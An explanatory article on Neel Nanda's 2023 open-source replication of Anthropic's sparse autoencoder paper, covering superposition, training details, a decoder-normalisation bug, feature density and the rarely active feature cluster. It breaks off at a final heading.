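# Neel Nanda's open-source replication of Anthropic's "Towards Monosemanticity"

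## Sparse autoencoders and the two experiments

In October 2023 the AI company Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023), a paper in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Anthropic trained a second, simpler network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on the internal activity of a small language model. The SAE split this activity into thousands of components, most of which people could interpret. Anthropic described the method in detail and published web pages for browsing the components, but kept the language model and the code private. Neel Nanda, then an interpretability researcher outside the company, repeated the experiment the same month on a language model that anyone can download.

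Nanda described his replication twice. The short version is in the Anthropic paper itself, which includes invited comments from outside researchers. The long version, *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023), is a post on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked sites where much AI safety research first appears. With the post, Nanda released two trained autoencoders, a tutorial for loading and interpreting them, and some training code that he called very rough. Anthropic's researchers had discussed preliminary results with him and advised him on preparing the training data, but he used a different language model, wrote his own code and trained the autoencoders himself.

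### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. Both experiments concern the MLP layer, which expands each token's vector into a much longer list, applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry, and maps the result back to the original length. Each entry in the longer list is a neuron, and its value on a given token is its activation.

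Studying such a layer by looking at which texts make each neuron respond often fails, because a single neuron can respond to unrelated kinds of text. One neuron in Anthropic's model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and vision models have them too. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the history of the idea, cites 2013 work in which Szegedy and colleagues found single neurons in vision models no easier to interpret than random mixtures of neurons.

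One hypothesis about why this happens, called superposition, is that a network represents more features (properties of the text that matter for its predictions) than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction across many neurons. A space with 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to each other, but it has room for far more that are nearly at right angles. Because the angles are not exact, activity along one direction interferes slightly with the others. This interference stays small as long as few features are active at once. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the tokens in Anthropic's training text, so a neuron that helps represent Arabic can nearly always help represent other features without the two being confused.

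Polysemantic neurons can arise even without superposition, which is partly why Anthropic's researchers turned to SAEs. They had first tried to build models in which superposition could not occur, even ones where only one neuron could be active at a time, but the neurons still responded to mixtures of features. Bricken and colleagues explain this with a toy case in which a single neuron is either on or off, and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, A, B, C and D, are each followed by a different token. If the neuron responds only to A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss (prediction error) of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron responds to either A or B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training on next-token prediction therefore favours the neuron that responds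 to two features. The researchers concluded that they would have to take an ordinary model and separate the features in its activity afterwards.

Some researchers now question whether neurons are such a bad starting point. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAEs do. But many others still assume superposition in their work. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a 2026 article in the same series as Anthropic's paper, starts from the premise that polysemantic neurons are an obstacle to reading a network's weights directly.

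### How a sparse autoencoder works

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input after passing it through some intermediate form. In a sparse autoencoder the intermediate form is much longer than the input but consists almost entirely of zeros. Anthropic's version has two steps:

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Here x is the list of neuron activations on one token, 512 numbers in Anthropic's model. The SAE subtracts a vector b_d, which is the same for every input and is initialised near the centre of the data. It then multiplies the result by the matrix W_e. Each row of W_e is an encoder direction, and it produces a larger number the more strongly the input points that way. The SAE adds an offset b_e, and the ReLU function replaces every negative number with zero. The resulting list, f, has one entry per unit of the autoencoder. Researchers also call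 these units features, because they are meant to estimate the features in the language model.

The second step reconstructs the input. The SAE multiplies each column of W_d, called a decoder direction, by the matching entry of f, sums the results, and adds b_d back. The output x̂ should be close to x. Each feature therefore has one direction for detecting something in the neurons and another for adding it to the reconstruction, and the equations don't require the two to match.

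Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimise, on average over tokens,

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the feature activations (none of which can be negative) times a constant λ. Without the penalty, the SAE could use any number of features on every token. The penalty keeps most features at zero on most tokens, because activating a feature lowers the loss only if it reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty. The value of λ has to be chosen carefully. Nanda set it too high in his first few attempts, and nearly all the features died, meaning that they never activated.

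It is not obvious that this should work. The SAE in Anthropic's main run, which the paper labels A/1, has to infer the values of 4,096 features from 512 numbers, a problem with infinitely many solutions. Only the assumption that the right solution is sparse narrows them down, and finding the sparsest solution exactly is NP-hard, which in practice means intractable at this size. An SAE approximates it with one matrix multiplication and a ReLU, which takes little compute. Anthropic's researchers also tried stronger classical algorithms, but they preferred the SAE because it scales to billions of examples and because a stronger algorithm might find features that the language model itself cannot read. An MLP layer is built much like an SAE, so the model can plausibly detect whatever the SAE can.

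Before Anthropic's paper, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the research company Conjecture, had proposed the method as a remedy for superposition in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They generated artificial activations from a known set of directions, twice as many as there were dimensions, and were slightly surprised to find that the decoder of a simple SAE recovered those directions. Their results on a small language model looked different enough from the artificial case that they called for more experiments. *Replication Conjecture's sparse coding in toy models* describes how other researchers rebuilt the artificial-data experiment and shared their version, because Conjecture's code was proprietary.

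Shortly before Anthropic's paper, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) applied SAEs to two open models of 70 million and 410 million parameters in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They published their code, so anyone who wanted to train an SAE in October 2023 already had a starting point. But they had worked mainly on the residual stream, the running vector that passes from layer to layer, and their SAEs used the same weights for encoder and decoder. They had also trained on far less data than Anthropic, 10 million tokens against 8 billion, according to *Comparing Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning to Ours*, a post by one of Cunningham's co-authors. Nanda's release gave outsiders trained SAEs of Anthropic's kind, on the MLP layer of a one-layer model, the same setting in which Anthropic had made its claims.

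### The two set-ups

Anthropic's researchers chose a one-layer model because it is about the simplest language model that nobody knows how to interpret. The output of its only MLP layer feeds almost directly into the prediction of the next token, so it is easy to calculate which tokens a feature makes more likely. Nanda also used a one-layer model, GELU-1L, which is available through TransformerLens, his open-source interpretability library.

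| | Anthropic, run A/1 | Nanda |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | One-layer transformer, private | GELU-1L, one-layer transformer, open |
| MLP neurons | 512, with ReLU | 2,048, with GELU |
| Width of each token's vector outside the MLP | 128 | 512 |
| Training text of the language model | 100 billion tokens from the Pile | 22 billion tokens: 80% web text, 20% Python code |
| SAE features | 4,096 | 16,384 |
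| Features per neuron | 8 | 8 |
| Activation vectors used to train the SAE | About 8 billion | About 2 billion |
| L1 coefficient λ | 0.004 | 0.003 |
| Loss recovered | 79% | 92% |

The Pile is a public text collection that includes a good deal of scientific writing. GELU is a smooth variant of ReLU that can output slightly negative values, so an inactive neuron in Nanda's model usually has a value just below zero rather than exactly zero. The two values of λ are close but may not create similar pressure towards sparsity, because the penalty's effect depends on the scale of the activations and on how the loss terms are averaged or summed. Anthropic's researchers averaged the squared error over the entries of the vector but summed the L1 term, and a different choice would change the strength of the penalty at λ = 0.004.

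Nanda's SAE took about 12 hours to train on one A6000, a workstation graphics card. A single researcher with modest hardware could therefore run the whole experiment, even though Nanda's language model had four times as many neurons as Anthropic's.

Nanda changed too much to reproduce Anthropic's figures, so whether any single number matches is weak evidence of whether either team made a mistake. But the changes make his run a useful test of whether the method works on other models. Anthropic's researchers had trained a second transformer to see whether the same features would appear again, but they changed only its random starting point and kept the architecture and training data the same. Nanda used a different activation function, text and code. If the method had depended on some peculiarity of Anthropic's model, it should have worked less well on his.

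### How much of the layer the SAEs captured

Squared error alone is a poor guide to whether an SAE has captured what the layer does. Both language models map their neurons down to a vector a quarter as long, so three quarters of the dimensions in the neuron activations, as Nanda points out, cannot affect the model's output. An SAE spends effort on rebuilding them all the same. Both teams therefore also measured what happens to the language model's predictions when the SAE's reconstruction takes the place of the real activations. The measure is loss recovered:

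loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_model)

L_model is the language model's ordinary loss, L_SAE is its loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the MLP activations, and L_zero is its loss when those activations are all set to zero. A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and one no better than zeroing the activations scores 0%. In a hypothetical example where the model's loss is 3.00 and zeroing the activations raises it to 4.00, a reconstruction that gives a loss of 3.08 scores 92%.

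Nanda's SAE scored 92%, and the figure was still rising when training ended. Anthropic's A/1 run scored 79%, and its widest run, with 131,072 features (256 per neuron), reached 94.5%.

Loss recovered alone can't show whether Nanda's SAE was better than A/1 or nearly as good as the widest run. The scores come from different language models, whose MLP layers may be easier or harder to reconstruct. Sparsity is a bigger problem, because an SAE can raise its loss recovered by letting more features fire. Researchers measure sparsity by L0, the average number of features active on a token. At the extreme, an SAE for GELU-1L could devote two features to each neuron, one for positive values and one for negative values. It would need only 4,096 of its 16,384 features to reconstruct everything perfectly and score 100%, but it would explain nothing because those features would only repeat the neurons'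 activations.

Nanda did not give an L0 in the post. Arthur Conmy, who trained further SAEs on the same model that autumn, wrote in *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs* (2023) that two of his were "more than 10x as sparse as Neel's SAEs by L0". This suggests that Nanda got the 92% with many features active at once, at least compared with what was possible a couple of months later.

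Researchers now commonly report loss recovered and L0 together. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues), which Nanda co-wrote after joining Google DeepMind, compares SAEs by the loss they recover at a given L0, with GELU-1L among the test models. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue that L0 has a correct value for a given model. They say an SAE blends features that tend to occur together if its L0 is too low, and finds degenerate solutions that also blend them if its L0 is too high. If they are right, an SAE that recovers more loss than others at the same L0 may still not have found the features the language model uses.

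The baseline also makes both teams' results look better than they are. A language model isn't trained with an MLP layer that outputs nothing, so deleting the layer makes its predictions much worse, and almost any reasonable substitute recovers a good part of the loss. Bricken and colleagues call the deleted layer "an especially bad baseline" and treat the percentages as overestimates. They add that in informal tests they could match the high percentages of a dictionary with thousands of features by training a new transformer with a small MLP.

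Nanda reported a number that helps to correct for this. When he replaced every activation vector with the average one, so that the layer gave the same output whatever the text, the model already recovered 25% without using any features. Measured from that baseline, his SAE closed 67 of the remaining 75 points, or about 89%. Anthropic's paper has no matching figure, so A/1's result can't be corrected in the same way. Later researchers have often preferred the average as the starting point. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), for example, reports reconstruction error relative to the error of always predicting the mean activations.

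After these corrections, the 92% still shows that Nanda's SAE carried most of the information that GELU-1L needs from its MLP layer, so the features he went on to inspect were not just a by-product of a failed training run. Loss recovered does not measure whether those features were good.

### A bug in the decoder

Nanda also disclosed a mistake in his training code. In Anthropic's design every decoder direction has length 1, and his did not.

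The L1 penalty depends on this rule. A feature with activation 4 and a decoder direction of length 1 contributes a vector of length 4 to the reconstruction and incurs a penalty of 4λ. Doubling the length of the decoder direction and halving the feature's encoder weights and offset reduces the activation to 2 and the penalty to 2λ, but leaves the contribution unchanged. Without the rule, training could in principle repeat this change and shrink the penalty towards zero while making the features no sparser. Cunningham and colleagues give this as their reason for fixing the length of the dictionary vectors.

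Anthropic's researchers at first reset each decoder direction to length 1 after every training step. They then found it slightly better to remove, before the step, the part of the update parallel to the direction, which would change its length. Nanda removed that part but left out the reset. Removing it is not enough on its own, because a small step at right angles to a vector still makes it slightly longer, and over hundreds of thousands of steps the lengths can drift.

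Nanda wrote that the decoder lengths ended up carrying "some real signal" and that the bug may have affected his other results. He did not report retraining without it, so the size of the effect is unknown. The bug probably matters most for sparsity. For the same contribution, a feature with a long decoder direction received a smaller sparsity penalty than one with a short direction, so the value of λ in the table overstates the penalty on long-direction features. Activation sizes can be compared between features only after multiplying each by its decoder length. Loss recovered is more reliable because it depends only on the finished reconstruction. Measurements that use only the angle of a direction or the relative sizes of its entries are also more reliable, although training under an uneven penalty could have shifted the directions themselves.

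### What Nanda tested

The replication covers the first half of Anthropic's paper better than the second. Nanda trained SAEs by nearly the same method, measured the loss they recovered, counted how often each feature activated, and read through a small sample of features to see whether they made sense. He also went beyond the paper in places, mainly by examining how each feature's directions relate to individual neurons and to each other.

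Nanda did not attempt Anthropic's more formal tests of interpretability. In one, a team member used a rubric to score 412 activation ranges from 162 features and neurons, without knowing which were features and which were neurons. In another, Anthropic's language model Claude wrote an explanation of each feature, then predicted from that explanation alone where the feature would activate on new text.

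Nanda's experiment was not designed to test two further findings from "Towards Monosemanticity". The first is feature splitting, in which broad features divide into narrower ones as larger SAEs are trained on the same model. When Anthropic's researchers went from 512 features to 4,096, a single feature for base64, a way of encoding data as text, became three. Nanda described SAEs of only one size, so he could not make this comparison. The second finding is that features recur across language models. Anthropic's team matched each feature in A/1 with its closest counterpart from the second transformer and found a median correlation of 0.72 between their activations, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Nanda trained another SAE from a different random seed, but on the same GELU-1L, which tests the stability of the autoencoder rather than of the language model's features.

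Nanda judged a few features by eye but did not judge the neurons of GELU-1L in the same way. This simpler omission may be the one that matters most to Anthropic's argument. "Towards Monosemanticity" says its most important claim is that features are significantly more monosemantic than neurons, meaning more likely to respond to only one thing. Nanda's results can support the claim that an SAE finds interpretable features in a second model, but not that those features are easier to interpret than the neurons they replace.

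## How interpretable the features were, and how they relate to neurons

### Nanda's sample of eight features

About 60% of the features in Nanda's SAE activated on fewer than 1 token in 10,000, and these rare features did not seem interpretable. He therefore set them aside and took a quick look at the first eight of the rest, six of which seemed interpretable. He noted in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper* that he had not studied the question rigorously.

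Nanda described five features from the sample. One activated on title case, the capitalised style of headlines, and made the model more likely to predict tokens that start with a capital letter or come in the middle of a word. Another activated on a connective followed by a pronoun, as in "and I", and made the token "'ll" more likely, as in "and I'll". Two responded to one token each, one to the word "though" and the other to an opening bracket followed by a quotation mark. The fifth activated on the token after "de", "se" or "le", especially "de".

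Eight features are too few to estimate the share of interpretable features precisely. If they were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 35% to 97%. The estimate would also apply only to the 40% of the SAE's features outside the rare cluster. If six in eight of those were interpretable and none of the rare features were, about 30% of the whole SAE would be interpretable. That is about 4,900 features, compared with 2,048 neurons in the layer, although some of the features might respond to the same thing.

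Anthropic's blinded rating is much stronger evidence than Nanda's assessment. Nanda knew he was looking at features and gave no criteria for interpretability, whereas Anthropic's rater used a rubric to score each one out of 14. The rater gave points for confidence in an interpretation, its specificity, and how well it fitted both the tokens that activated the feature and the tokens the feature made more likely. Bricken and colleagues also sampled examples from 11 equal intervals between zero and each feature's highest activation, because many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning when researchers read only the examples that activate them most strongly.

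The median score was 12 for feature intervals and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 meant that the rater could not form a hypothesis about the neuron. The sample left out dead and ultra-low-frequency features, but these made up only 11% of A/1. The evaluation's main weaknesses are that it relied on one rater, an author of the paper, and that the 412 ratings are not independent, because many concern the same feature or neuron. Weaker activations fitted the interpretations less well than strong ones, which Bricken and colleagues took as a possible sign that the features were "not quite right".

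### What an SAE finds in a model with random weights

Even a reliable rating can't show whether a feature reflects something the language model learned or just a pattern in the text. Each token enters the model as a fixed vector, so information about which token it is can pass through the layers even if their weights are random. An SAE trained on such a model could easily find a feature for the word "though". Researchers can check for this by training another SAE on a copy of the model with randomised weights and comparing the two sets of features, but Nanda did not run this control.

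Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE on a randomised version of their transformer, made by shuffling the entries within each weight matrix. The SAE found many features for single tokens, such as "span", "file" and "nature". It also found features that activated on seemingly arbitrary parts of broad contexts such as computer code, and the researchers could not make much sense of these. Human raters found the trained model's features more interpretable, but in the automated test with Claude, the randomised model's features had the higher median score. More of them responded to a single token, and such features are very easy to explain and predict. When single-token features were excluded, the trained model's features scored higher, and the randomised model's scored about as poorly as neurons.

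*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that automated scores can be just as misleading in larger models. The researchers trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia, an open family of models, using models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and versions of each with random weights. For each of 100 features per SAE, a language model wrote an explanation and used it to judge whether the tokens highlighted in a text activated the feature. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The gap was wider in the smallest models, which are closer in size to GELU-1L.

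Heap and colleagues cite Anthropic's experiment as a case where automated scores did separate trained from random one-layer models, but Anthropic's own appendix gives the random model the higher median score. The two papers agree more closely on what the features are like. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activations spread over different tokens. In the random models, features tended to respond to one token or a few and did not grow more complex in later layers, whereas features in the trained models did. The researchers conclude that a high average score is not enough to show that SAEs have found what a model learned, not that SAEs fail to find it. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, extend the point to other interpretability methods and argue that researchers should test every explanation against explicit alternatives.

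These controls weaken some of Nanda's examples more than others. His two single-token features are poor evidence that the SAE found anything GELU-1L had learned, because a model with random weights would probably produce similar ones. The title-case and "and I" features are better evidence because Nanda also reported how they affect the model's predictions. An SAE trains only on the neuron activations, not on the weights that turn them into predictions. If a feature that detects "and I" also makes "'ll" more likely, the sensible match between what it detects and what it predicts has to come from the language model, as Bricken and colleagues argue for their own features. The feature for the token after "de" is harder to judge. The MLP layer can respond to the previous token only if the attention layer carries that information forward, but random attention weights might carry some of it too.

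### How many neurons each feature used

Nanda was more surprised by how the features were built out of neurons. A feature's decoder direction has 2,048 entries, one for each neuron in GELU-1L. For every feature outside the rare cluster, Nanda squared these entries and calculated what share of the total belonged to the largest one, and what share belonged to the next nine. He used the decoder rather than the encoder because he expected it to be closer to the direction in which the language model represents the feature. He then sorted the features into three groups:

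| Group | Rule | Share of features |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly one neuron | Top neuron above 35%, next nine below 10% | 3.9% |
| About ten neurons | Everything not in the other two groups | 4.0% |
| Dense | Top ten neurons together below 35% | 92.1% |

Nanda had expected many more features to use only a few neurons. Only a small set of neurons is active on any given token, so single neurons and small groups of them seemed natural for an SAE to learn. Such features would also be easier for him to reason about. He could think of a neuron with one meaning as a soft threshold, which adds up evidence for a feature and activates when there is enough. He could perhaps think of fewer than ten neurons working together in the same way, but he had "no idea how to reason about" features spread over many more.

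A second measurement showed that neurons still mattered. Excess kurtosis measures how far a few extreme values dominate a list of numbers. For the entries w of a decoder direction, with mean m and standard deviation s, it is

average of ((w − m)/s)⁴ − 3

The fourth power makes large entries count for far more than small ones, and subtracting 3 sets the value for a normal distribution to zero. A random direction's entries are close to normally distributed, so its excess kurtosis is near zero. Nearly all of the SAE's features had clearly higher excess kurtosis than Nanda's random baseline. The highest was about 1,700, and the maximum, for a direction that lies exactly along one of 2,048 neurons, is about 2,040. If neurons were no different from any other directions in the space, the features' excess kurtosis should also have been near zero. Researchers describe this difference by saying that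 the neuron basis is privileged.

The two results seem to conflict because "dense" covers a wide range. A short calculation, which is not in Nanda's post, illustrates this. In a random direction over 2,048 neurons, the ten largest entries hold about 5% of the squared weight. A feature with 30% of its squared weight in ten neurons is therefore about six times as concentrated as chance would make it, yet it falls below the 35% cutoff and counts as dense. If those ten neurons have equal shares and the remaining 70% is spread like random noise, the feature's excess kurtosis is about 17. The 92.1% figure therefore means that ten neurons are not enough to describe most features, not that the features are spread evenly over the layer.

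Anthropic's model had at least one feature of this intermediate kind, a feature for Arabic script. Bricken and colleagues found that 27 of the 512 neurons had decoder entries of at least 0.1 in magnitude for this feature. A random direction of the same length would have about 12 such entries. The feature's three largest entries were all negative, so it partly consists of certain neurons being less active than usual. Reading through neurons one at a time would not have revealed the feature, because Arabic script appeared only once when the researchers looked at the 20 strongest examples for every neuron.

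Nanda could not rule out that the SAE's features contain a lot of noise and that the true features are "far sparser". If a true feature uses ten neurons or fewer and the SAE adds noise spread at random over the whole layer, the top ten neurons would fall below 35% of the decoder direction's squared length only if noise made up about two thirds of it. That much noise in nine features out of ten, as his result would require, seems unlikely in an SAE that recovered 92% of the loss, but noise in dimensions that cannot affect the model's output would leave the loss unchanged.

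The size of a decoder entry is also an imperfect guide to how much a neuron matters to a feature. Bricken and colleagues looked for the neuron most similar to a feature using either the largest decoder entry or the correlation between activations. They found the correlation more reliable, possibly because some neurons have much larger activations than others. Nanda's shares don't adjust for these differences in scale. He also didn't test whether dense features are harder to interpret, although some of the features that made sense to him were fairly dense.

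### The return to neurons in 2026

Three years later, several researchers argued that neurons are much easier to interpret than Anthropic's median score of 0 suggested. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay for the interpretability company Goodfire, Nick Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron "poles" in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A neuron's positive and negative activations count as separate poles. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and Cammarata does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

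On this account, much apparent polysemanticity comes from neurons starting to detect related things during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last of these might conclude that the neuron mixed two unrelated things. The 90% is a preliminary estimate, and Cammarata says it depends on how far down the activation range one looks and on what counts as one thing.

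Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran more direct tests in the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. On each pass, they removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert layers of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a larger open model, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. They found that most neurons have a single function or one that far outweighs the rest, though some are "genuinely polysemantic".

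*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which Anthropic published in November, makes a similar argument. It looks at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates on text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on text about the Gospel of John. The topics are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds the name John to the output. In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

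These findings are compatible with Nanda's 92.1%, because he measured how many neurons make up one SAE feature, while the 2026 studies mostly examined how many roles one neuron has. A feature for recipes in French, for example, could draw on dozens of neurons for French words, foods, quantities and instructions, each with a clear role of its own. Shone and Dunlap found something similar when they studied how models recall facts. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

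The newer work conflicts, at least on the surface, with Anthropic's 2023 finding that neurons are hard to interpret. Some of the difference may come from the method, because Anthropic's rater scored the whole activation range, while Cammarata's estimate gives most weight to strong activations. The models also differ greatly. Anthropic's one-layer model had only 512 neurons, so each might well have had a broader or more mixed role. GELU-1L is much closer to that model than to Qwen3-32B, so the 2026 results are weak evidence about the neurons that Nanda's features were meant to improve on.

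Model size affects how many neurons matter on each token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit of a 2.9% rise in loss to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model had to keep per token fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as size increased, though the number kept rose about twentyfold. If the share keeps rising as models shrink to one layer, GELU-1L may depend on a large part of its MLP layer at once, which would make dense features less surprising.

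Nanda's measurements don't settle whether his features are evidence of superposition, because they show which neurons make up a feature but not what those neurons do when the feature is inactive. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that well-trained models working near full capacity use something like superposition in the residual stream but not in their MLP neurons, partly because interference everywhere would create too much noise. On that view, a dense SAE feature is a combination of neurons that already have their own meanings. Even without superposition, an SAE could find thousands more interpretable features than there are neurons, because 2,048 neurons can combine in far more than 2,048 ways.

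## Encoder directions and the rarely active features

### Why detecting a feature and representing it can differ

Nanda measured density on decoder directions, but each SAE feature also has an encoder direction, and in his SAE the two were often far apart. He compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For features outside the rare cluster, the median similarity was 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees.

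*Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper* attributes the gap between a feature's encoder and decoder directions to their different roles. The encoder direction detects the feature, while the decoder direction represents it. The best encoder direction for each feature would be its decoder direction if all decoder directions were at right angles, but superposition prevents them from all being at right angles.

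For example, suppose there are two neurons, and feature 1 has the decoder direction (1, 0) while feature 2 has (0.6, 0.8). When only feature 2 is active, at strength 1, the neuron activations are (0.6, 0.8). Projecting them onto (1, 0) gives 0.6, so the SAE would register feature 1 even though it is absent. Projecting them onto (1, −0.75) gives 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. When only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, both projections give 1. The projection onto (1, −0.75) therefore gives the correct strength for feature 1 regardless of feature 2's strength, even though that direction's cosine similarity with feature 1's decoder direction is only 0.8.

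The SAE could also remove the false reading with a negative offset, but an offset of −0.6 would cut the true reading from 1 to 0.4. Tilting has drawbacks too. The vector (1, −0.75) has length 1.25, so random noise in the neurons causes a 25% larger error in the reading. The tilt also cancels only feature 2, so a third feature in the same two dimensions would still register unless it lay along the same line.

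Cunningham and colleagues had tied the encoder and decoder weights together, which forces the cosine similarity between each feature's encoder and decoder directions to be 1. Nanda left the weights untied, and after training the similarities were far below 1, which he read as evidence against tying. The two directions were still clearly related, since two random directions over 2,048 neurons rarely have a cosine similarity above 0.05. The distribution of similarities also seemed to have two peaks, a large one near 0.5 and another near 0.75, which Nanda couldn't explain.

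Another measurement is consistent with the encoder and decoder having separate jobs. Bricken and colleagues plotted the dot product of each feature's encoder and decoder vectors and found it tightly concentrated near 1 for frequently active features. A commenter on Nanda's post found a very similar distribution in one of his released SAEs. When the dot product is 1, applying the encoder vector to the feature's own contribution recovers its full strength, as (1, −0.75) does in the example. If the decoder vector has length 1, a cosine similarity of 0.5 then implies an encoder vector twice as long, with a large component at right angles to the decoder. Any cancelling of interference has to come from that component.

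It is less clear whether interference explains all of the difference between encoder and decoder directions. Another commenter compared the decoder directions of the frequently active features with each other. Their cosine similarities had a variance of 0.002, four times what random directions would give, but the typical overlap was still only about 0.045, so most pairs interfere very little. The difference could come from a few close neighbours, where Bricken and colleagues saw encoder weights shifted to prevent crosstalk, or from many weak overlaps added together. Nanda trained no tied SAE for comparison. His figure of 0.5 shows that the two directions differ when trained freely, but not how much worse a tied SAE would have done on GELU-1L or whether its features would have been harder to interpret.

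### Thousands of features with one encoder direction

The roughly 9,800 rare features formed a separate hump in the distribution of activation frequencies. Nanda found that nearly all of them had almost the same encoder direction, with 97.5% having a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the group's mean encoder direction. Their decoder directions were scattered, and no single direction explained much of the variation among them.

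Features that share an encoder direction all measure the same quantity and differ mainly in how large it must be before they activate. An input that is extreme in that direction can therefore activate almost the whole cluster, and Nanda found one that activated 95% of the rare features. The SAE has no obvious use for thousands of features that detect the same thing. As a commenter pointed out, one decoder direction should be enough to represent it. Removing the cluster also had very little effect on the reconstruction, lowering loss recovered only from 92% to 91%.

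Nanda compared his 60% with Anthropic's A/1 run, where 4% of features were dead and 7% were ultra-low-frequency. However, the two used different cutoffs. Anthropic counted a feature as ultra-low-frequency only if it activated on fewer than 1 in a million tokens, while Nanda's cutoff was 1 in 10,000. By the end of Nanda's training, most features in his cluster activated on between 1 in 32,000 and 1 in 10,000 tokens, so hardly any of the cluster would have met Anthropic's definition. Some features that Anthropic counted as normal might also have fallen below Nanda's cutoff. The clusters probably still differed in size. Nanda suspected that his resampling method was the cause, because it gave very rare features new random weights instead of following Anthropic's more elaborate procedure. *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs* later found this simpler method significantly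 worse on the same language model.

Nanda tried several ways to find out what the shared direction meant. The texts that scored highest on it had little in common, and edits that seemed to preserve their meaning lowered their scores. The direction was not concentrated in a few neurons. It did not favour a small set of output tokens, although it correlated with tokens that begin with a space. It also seemed unrelated to the MLP layer's average activation, the overall size of its activations, or the main directions in which they vary.

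He then tried to get rid of it by training a new SAE, keeping its weights at right angles to the shared direction at every step. The new SAE also formed a cluster of rarely active features that resembled each other, but they pointed in a different direction.

### What agreement between two seeds can show

Nanda trained another SAE from a different random seed to check whether the direction was an accident of training. This SAE also had a cluster of rarely active features, and the mean encoder directions of the two clusters had a cosine similarity of 0.96. He called this agreement "by far the weirdest result" and guessed from it that the direction reflected a property of the language model.

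A new seed changes the SAE's starting weights but leaves nearly everything else the same, including the language model, the SAE's equations and the L1 penalty. Agreement between seeds therefore rules out an accident of the starting weights, but it doesn't show whether the shared encoder direction comes from the language model or from the training method. If the L1 penalty pushes every useless feature towards the direction that best keeps it inactive, every seed will produce that direction. The direction would depend on GELU-1L's activations, and in that sense it would be a fact about the model, but GELU-1L might not use it for anything. A better test would keep the language model and change the method, for example by using an SAE that does not subtract b_d from its input.

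### Features on their way to dying

A commenter on the post suggested that the rare features were still turning into dead ones. Anthropic had reported that longer training killed more of its rarest features. A feature's encoder weights change only when it activates, so the process slows as the feature activates less often, and a nearly dead feature may need a huge number of steps to die completely.

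On this account, the best encoder direction for a useless feature is the one that minimises its average activation,

w* = argmin_w E[ReLU(w · x + b)]

where x is the input, b the feature's offset and E the average over the data. Geometrically, w* defines a boundary with almost all the data on one side. If the answer depends only weakly on b, all the dying features will converge on the same w*. Nothing comparable pulls their decoder directions together, so those stay scattered. The direction would have no meaning to find, because training selected it for silence over the whole dataset and not for activity on any particular kind of text. There could also be several boundaries that leave nearly all the data on one side, which would explain why a new direction appeared when Nanda excluded the old one.

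Nanda found this "pretty persuasive", and it explains more of his observations than his own guess does. But two observations don't fit it well. A feature being pushed towards never activating should have a large negative offset, as the rare features in one of Anthropic's runs did. The commenter checked one of Nanda's released SAEs and found that the rare features' offsets were no more negative than other features' offsets.

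The other difficulty is how the cluster changed during training. The commenter predicted that the rare features would become steadily rarer and never settle at a fixed frequency. Every 120 million tokens, Nanda reset features that activated on fewer than 1 token in 100,000. At around 1.6 billion tokens the rare features began to activate more often. They eventually rose above that threshold and were still becoming more frequent when training ended at 2 billion. The resets can't easily explain this, because the rise continued after the features were no longer being reset. A late change in b_d might be the cause, since it would affect thousands of features at once if they share an encoder direction, but that is speculation.

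Nanda later trained SAEs on gelu-2l, a two-layer relative of the model, and got truly dead features but few that activated very rarely. He had also switched from training on the neuron activations to training on the MLP layer's output, so it's unclear which change mattered.

### Anthropic's account

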